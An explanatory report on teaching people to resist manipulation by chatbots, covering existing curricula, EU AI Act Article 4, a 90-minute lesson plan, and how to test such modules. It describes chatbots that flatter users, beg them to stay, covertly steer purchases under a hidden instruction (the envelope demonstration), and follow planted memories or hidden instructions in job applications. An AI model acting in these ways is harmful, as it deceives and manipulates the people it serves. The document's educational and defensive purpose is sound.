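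MediaSmarts' *Interacting with AI*, a Canadian unit for grades 7 to 9, takes one 75-minute class, or two or three with an extra activity. Students compare digital friends with human ones, learn how a model predicts text, and "red-team" chatbots by looking for ways to make them misbehave. In the longer version, they also write a system prompt, the instructions for their own chatbot, including safety rules. This is a good way to see how much a system prompt matters, but it doesn't necessarily teach students to tell when someone else has written a harmful one.

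In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Aleksey Komissarov lists eight learning outcomes drawn from his own courses. The central one is trust calibration, in which learners decide whether to accept an answer, verify it or ask a human expert. They practise by sorting tasks by risk, from low (a birthday poem) to high (a contract clause). Other outcomes include criticising AI answers, knowing roughly how models work, and recognising tasks that don't suit AI.

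Komissarov taught 57 students in one of these courses in autumn 2025, without a control group or a validated test before and after the course. He later noticed that his outcomes matched the distortions that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations with Claude, but he acknowledges that such matches are easy to find in hindsight. His list is a teacher's considered judgement and still needs a controlled test.

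The most widely discussed framework is the AILit Framework, from the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. According to *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (Rowe, 2026), more than 2,000 people commented on the draft before the final version appeared on 18 June 2026. The framework lists 19 competences for primary and secondary schools, each with a classroom scenario at basic, intermediate and advanced level. In one advanced scenario, learners examine chatbot screenshots and discuss whether streak counts, character names or overly agreeable replies are meant to keep people engaged. At the basic level of the same competence, they only identify which everyday products use AI. Children who already use a companion app may need the advanced lesson much sooner.

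The table compares the mechanisms in earlier sections with the published outlines of the two lessons, Komissarov's list and the 19 competences.

| Mechanism | Common Sense lesson | MediaSmarts unit | Komissarov's outcomes | AILit Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of influence | Partly: the company's design | Partly: how models work, what companies collect | Partly: how models work | Yes: who builds systems, and for whose benefit |
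| Argument | Partly: confident tone | Partly: misinformation | Partly: checking claims | Partly: persuading or informing, checking claims |
| Agreement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in one scenario |
| Attachment | Yes, but not pressure to stay or pay | Yes | Hardly, as Komissarov admits | Partly: engagement features |
| Hidden steering | No | No | No | Partly: social media and music recommendations |
| Planted content | No | No | No | No |
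| Scams | No | No | No | No |

A 45-minute lesson has to leave things out, so a "no" is not a criticism. But even together, the four include nothing on planted instructions or scams, and very little on how a chatbot draws up a shortlist of products.

None of the four comes with test results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15, and the team has published its slides and a facilitator's script. The workshop teaches pupils how language models fail and when to reject a poor prompt or question an answer. It doesn't cover manipulation, but what it teaches makes it a useful model for the practical half of a module.

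### What Article 4 of the AI Act requires

Employers in the European Union also have a legal reason to provide training. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a weaker duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy. According to its preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

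The duty applies to organisations of every size, including those that only use a chatbot, and covers their staff and any contractors who operate AI on their behalf. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* explains that an organisation must consider what its people already know, which systems they use, and whom those systems affect. It does not have to follow a standard course, buy a certificate, appoint an AI officer or guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The regulator recommends recording what each course covered, how long it lasted and who attended, because a court or authority could treat poor AI literacy as a breach of the duty of care if someone comes to harm.

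Article 4 does not require anyone to teach customers or the general public. A school that uses AI must support its teachers, but pupils who use AI to learn probably aren't operating it on the school's behalf, so the duty wouldn't cover them. A module on manipulation meets only part of the duty, because staff also need to understand the other risks of the systems they work with. The law doesn't require certification, even if a company sells it as "Article 4 certification". *The think tank interface* reports that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires, so anyone buying one should ask the seller for test results.

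### What learners should be able to do

"Learners understand sycophancy" is a poor learning outcome because trainers can't see whether it has happened. An observable outcome describes something a learner does with a concrete example. A module on manipulation needs at least one such outcome for each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| Sources of influence | Sorts eight short cases by who caused the influence, and names who could fix each one |
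| Argument | Gets the opposing case from a new conversation, and finds the original source of one claim |
| Agreement | Rewrites a quarrel from the other person's side with the same facts, and compares the two verdicts |
| Attachment | Says goodbye once, and closes the app even if the reply objects |
| Hidden steering | Writes three criteria before seeing a recommendation, and rejects a top choice that fails one |
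| Planted content | Opens an assistant's saved memories, and deletes an entry she did not create |
| Scams | Ends an urgent request for money, and calls back on a number she already had |

A learner could pass several of these tasks by refusing everything, so each exercise also needs examples in which the right response is to go along. These could include a recommended washing machine that meets all three criteria, a saved memory that the user did create, or a call from the bank that turns out to be real when the user phones back.

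For most of these actions, nobody has tested whether they protect users from manipulation. Someone who shows she can perform one in a classroom may not remember to do it at home.

### A 90-minute lesson for adults

The following plan suits 12 to 20 adults with one trainer and, if possible, an assistant. The trainer prepares all the chatbot answers beforehand, so learners need no accounts and every group sees the same examples.

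| Minutes | Activity | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | The trainer explains the session and asks for consent | Consent sheet |
| 7–17 | Learners judge eight pieces of advice on their own | Test sheet, version 1 or 2 |
| 17–28 | The trainer reads a short warning, then pairs sort cases by source of influence | Eight cards |
| 28–46 | Demonstration and debriefing | Two printed answers, a sealed envelope, a laptop |
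| 46–56 | Pairs write the other side of a quarrel and compare two prepared verdicts | The user's message, two printed replies |
| 56–66 | Learners write criteria, then judge a shortlist of washing machines | Shortlist, table of facts |
| 66–76 | Three drills: a goodbye, a list of memories, an urgent call | Screenshots, the learners' own phones |
| 76–86 | Learners judge eight new pieces of advice | The other version of the test sheet |
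| 86–90 | Each learner chooses one check to use that week | Sheet with the checks and sources of help |

The warning should come after the first test, so that the test measures how learners behave without it. The trainer could say, "A chatbot can sound sure and be wrong. Someone may also have told it to persuade you, in which case you may hear only one side." This is close to the general warning that Orchinik and Rand found effective in political conversations.

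In the first drill, learners see two replies to a goodbye, one friendly and one that begs them to stay, and say what they would do after each. In the second, they search a printed list of saved memories for an entry that does not belong. In the last, the trainer plays a caller from the bank who says that someone is emptying the learner's account. The learner hangs up and finds the bank's phone number on her own card, which she keeps in her hand so that nobody else sees it.

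#### The demonstration

Printed answers about a trivial choice are safer than a live conversation with a manipulative chatbot. A live conversation would be more dramatic, but the chatbot might refuse, behave neutrally or touch on something painful. In this example, a village hall committee has £300 and can buy either a coffee machine or a bookcase.

1. Before the session, the trainer puts the committee's question to a chatbot twice. The first time she gives no special instructions. The second time she tells it to favour the coffee machine and to hide this aim.
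2. She checks both answers for false statements, prints them as A and B, and seals the hidden instruction in an envelope. She also notes the date and the model.
3. In class, she tells learners that one answer, both or neither may have a hidden aim. Each person writes down privately which item the committee should buy and which answers look suspicious.
4. Pairs list what each answer leaves out. The trainer opens a new conversation on the laptop and asks for the best case for the bookcase, and learners look up the source of one claim.
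5. The trainer opens the envelope and reports how many people guessed right, without asking who.

Learners commit to a prediction before they see the result, as in the workshop by Clerc and colleagues, where pupils predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer before they tried it. In some sessions, the trainer should print two answers generated without a hidden instruction, so that learners can't assume there is always something to find.

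The private vote matters because people react differently to making a mistake. One of Komissarov's students let AI design a whole program, saw it fail in front of the class and called it "humiliating". The student was more careful afterwards, and Komissarov thinks such disappointment is the part of the course that builds resistance. But one case isn't enough to show that embarrassment helped, and someone who feels foolish may not come back. A trainer should never clone a participant's voice, use a real companion account or secretly try to manipulate the group.

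#### Debriefing and consent

The trainer asks what each answer left out, what learners would want to know before they spent the money, and what they would still use the same chatbot for. The last question helps keep them from concluding that chatbots are always dishonest. She then corrects every misleading claim they have read. She also asks who could have prevented the slanted answer, and learners should hear that the company could have.

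The consent sheet explains in plain language that some examples will be unreliable, that nobody has to talk about their own chats, health or losses, and that anyone may skip an exercise or leave without giving a reason. It also states who will see the test answers. The trainer repeats the offer to skip before the drills, because someone may depend on a companion chatbot or may have lost money to a scammer. She stays for ten minutes afterwards in case anyone wants to talk privately, and keeps the numbers for a crisis line and the national fraud-reporting service ready. If she plans to publish the results, she should get an ethics review before the first session.

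### Changes for teenagers, older people and workplaces

For teenagers, a school can split the plan into two 45-minute lessons and change the examples. A phone can replace the washing machine, and a message from a friend's account asking for a game password can replace the bank's call. The friendship activity from MediaSmarts could replace the goodbye drill. For suggested text, the AILit Framework has a scenario in which learners collect their own ideas before they see any from an AI, then discuss how the AI's suggestions affect their originality and confidence.

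Clerc and colleagues obtained each pupil's agreement and a parent's consent. The pupils did not use personal accounts, and the researchers did not collect their conversations. A school should follow the same rules. The teacher should not ask who has an AI friend. Because a pupil may disclose something serious, the teacher should also tell the colleague responsible for child protection about the lesson in advance.

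The Pew survey described earlier found that most older Americans don't use chatbots. A lesson for them can begin with AI summaries in search results and telephone fraud, which can reach them anyway. The trainer can drop the list of memories, extend the urgent call to 20 minutes and let everyone practise it twice. She should use large print and allow more time for reading. She should also avoid suggesting that age makes people gullible, because people who believe that only fools fall for scams are less likely to report one. These changes come from practical experience of teaching adults, not from experiments with older learners.

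Workplace training should start with a list of the AI systems that staff use and what they use them for, as the Bundesnetzagentur recommends. Staff can then practise on tasks like their own. The quarrel exercise becomes judging a chatbot's praise for a weak project plan, and the shopping exercise becomes choosing a supplier. The planted memory becomes a hidden instruction in a job application, and the urgent call becomes an email asking to pay an invoice into a new account. Staff also need to know whom to tell when something goes wrong.

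Managers should see only group results, or staff will have a reason to hide their mistakes. Some employers send staff fake phishing emails without notice. Doing the same with a manipulative chatbot would undermine the consent that the rest of the lesson depends on.

### A 15-minute version

A trainer with only 15 minutes should teach one action well and cut both tests, the card-sorting and most of the drills. She reads the warning (one minute), compares the two printed answers with the group (six minutes), has everyone practise the action (six minutes) and asks when they will next need it (two minutes). The action depends on the audience. Shoppers can write criteria, older people can practise calling back, and someone in a quarrel can write the other person's version of it.

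Common Sense made a similar choice with its 20-minute lesson for ages 14 to 18, which covers only how and why chatbots sound human (Pradhan, *AI Chatbots*). A session this short can't measure its own effect, so the trainer should use it only if the exercise has been tested elsewhere, or else tell participants it is an introduction.

### Scoring discernment

A good module teaches people to reject slanted advice and still accept sound advice, so the test needs equal numbers of slanted and sound items. A simple score is the share of sound advice that learners accept minus the share of slanted advice they accept.

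| | Sound advice accepted | Slanted advice accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any module | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| After module A | 78% | 35% | 43 points |
| After module B | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The full table shows that module B made learners more suspicious of all advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the test had contained only slanted advice, B would have looked like the better module, because its learners' acceptance of that advice fell by 30 points instead of 25.

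Module B's drawback is larger in ordinary use, where most advice is presumably sound. Suppose 90 of every 100 pieces of advice are sound and 10 are slanted. Before any module, a learner accepts 72 sound pieces and 6 slanted ones. After module A, the learner accepts about 70 sound pieces and between 3 and 4 slanted ones. After module B, the learner accepts 45 sound pieces and 3 slanted ones, which is 3 fewer slanted pieces than before any module but also 27 fewer sound ones.

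Subtracting percentages is a little crude, because a change from 50% to 45% is easier to produce than one from 6% to 1%. Researchers often instead use signal detection analysis, which converts each percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve before subtracting. The result is 0.59 before any module, 1.16 after A and 0.52 after B, so by this measure B is slightly worse than no module.

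The French workshop is a real example of such results. Each pupil received six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts were good and three left out necessary information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the weak prompts and 74.4% of the good ones, a gap of 22.9 points. The control group accepted 66.7% and 79.2%, a gap of 12.5 points. This pattern resembles module A, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The groups differed more clearly on other measures. After accepting a weak prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the control group. They also judged more accurately whether an answer was correct.

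Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found something closer to module B. They randomly assigned pupils in their last year of secondary school either to a control group or to a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. Everyone then solved mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Pupils adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not significantly reduce this. The text did lead pupils to ignore more of the correct recommendations, according to the University of Warwick's summary.

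Writing the test is harder than scoring it. Slanted advice can still be good, as when a sponsored washing machine really is the best one, so each slanted example needs a fault that a careful learner could find, such as a machine that exceeds the buyer's noise limit. Some of the sound examples should be enthusiastic or one-sided for a good reason. Otherwise, learners can score well by rejecting anything cheerful. Two people who did not write the examples should be able to sort them correctly into slanted and sound.

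The question on the sheet should be "Would you act on this now?", so that wanting to check first counts as not accepting. Half the learners take version 1 before the lesson and version 2 after it, and the other half do the reverse, in case one version is easier. With only four sound and four slanted examples, one changed answer moves a person's score by 25 points, so the scores are useful for groups but shouldn't go on anyone's record.

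### Testing the module

Learners may score better at the end of a lesson just because they have had practice with the test. To tell whether the lesson caused the improvement, the trainer needs a control group, as in the persuasion experiments.

She should assign people to groups at random. Clerc and colleagues could not do this because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the classes may have differed from the start. Also, 27 of the pupils who attended the workshop, roughly a quarter, were absent from the test. If the absent pupils were less motivated, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

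The control group should get an equally long lesson on something else, such as the history of AI. Researchers call this an active control. Without it, any benefit might come from 90 extra minutes of attention or practice with a chatbot. A third group could hear only the one-minute warning. Such a warning roughly halved persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, so a 90-minute module should do better than that to justify the extra time.

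The test should mainly measure what people do. For example, each participant could talk to a chatbot instructed to promote one of two harmless purchases, and the trainer would count how many choose the promoted one. Participants consent in advance to a conversation in which the chatbot may try to influence them, and learn its instructions afterwards. A second chatbot should recommend something good for honest reasons, because a test with only a manipulative chatbot can't distinguish people who recognize manipulation from people who resist every recommendation. Fan and colleagues included both kinds of chatbot when they tested their tutorial.

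Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In the French study, pupils' answers about their attitudes to AI and their thinking habits did not reliably predict how they behaved or how well they solved the problems. Questionnaires can still help explain a result, for example if people say they trust chatbots less but follow their advice just as often.

A delayed retest shows whether the learning lasts. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites evidence that inoculation against misinformation begins to weaken after about 13 days without a reminder, so four weeks would be a reasonable minimum delay. The retest needs new examples, including some that use a mechanism the lesson did not cover, to show whether the skill transfers. With enough participants, the trainer can randomly choose half to take only the later test, so that an earlier one doesn't remind them of the lesson.

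She should write down her main measure and how she will analyse it before she sees any results. If she looks at ten measures and reports the best one, she will often find an improvement that happened by chance.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 60% of the control group choose what the chatbot promotes, and the trainer hopes her module will lower this to 45%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large if it is real (the test's power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the module does nothing (the significance level). On the normal curve, these choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96. The number of people needed in each group is

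(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)²

which is 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170. The middle part measures how much results vary by chance, and the last part is the squared size of the effect. Because of the square, half the effect needs about four times as many people. To detect a fall from 60% to 52.5%, each group would need about 680.

If 30% of participants miss the retest, the trainer needs to start with about 243 in each group to finish with 170.

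Assigning whole classes raises the required number of pupils again, because pupils in the same class share a teacher and talk to each other. If 5% of the variation in results lies between classes and each class has 25 pupils, the number grows by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05, or 2.2, to about 374 pupils, or 15 classes, in each group. The French study had 116 pupils in total, so its uncertain results are unsurprising.

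Few schools or libraries can recruit 340 adults, let alone 30 classes. A trainer who compares two groups of 20 has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%, so finding "no significant difference" is almost no evidence about whether the module works. Several organisations can get a larger sample by teaching the same lesson and combining their results. Having each participant make many decisions also helps, though 20 people who each judge eight pieces of advice are still a sample of 20. A single class can still show which instructions confuse people and which exercises run over time.

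### How modules fail

Outdated examples are the easiest failure to spot. Learners open the product and can't find the setting shown on the slide, or they look for clumsy spelling in a scam message that an AI has written without mistakes. A module can also look successful on old examples and fail on new ones, so some of the test examples should be from the past three months. Every printed example needs a date and a model name, and the trainer should repeat the demonstration with a current model before each course.

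Some modules increase confidence without increasing skill. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. A trainer can check for this by asking learners to guess how many of the eight answers they got right. If the average guess rises from five to seven after the lesson while the average score stays at five, the lesson has increased only their confidence.

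Learners who develop blanket distrust accept sound advice less often, as in module B. This can seem like a success in class, where they proudly find fault with everything. In *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau of Paderborn University asked people to classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Telling participants to be sceptical did not improve their decisions and tended to make them worse. The remedy is to add more sound examples to the exercises and have learners explain why they would accept them.

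A lesson can also leave people thinking that being manipulated is their own fault. One sign of this is that learners say in the debriefing that they should have been more careful, and nobody mentions the company that wrote the instructions. If every remedy on the module's list begins with "check" or "remember", the module has made users responsible for problems that only a developer or provider can correct. To avoid this, learners decide in the card-sorting exercise who could fix each case, and the final handout should explain how to report a harmful chatbot to its provider, a consumer organisation or a regulator.

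It is harder to notice when a demonstration distresses people, because someone who is upset may go quiet or miss the next session. The trainer can compare the module group's attendance with the control group's, and ask anonymously at the end whether anything was upsetting. If a learner becomes distressed, the assistant should offer to leave the room with her while the others continue. The trainer should then replace the example, even if it gave the best test results.
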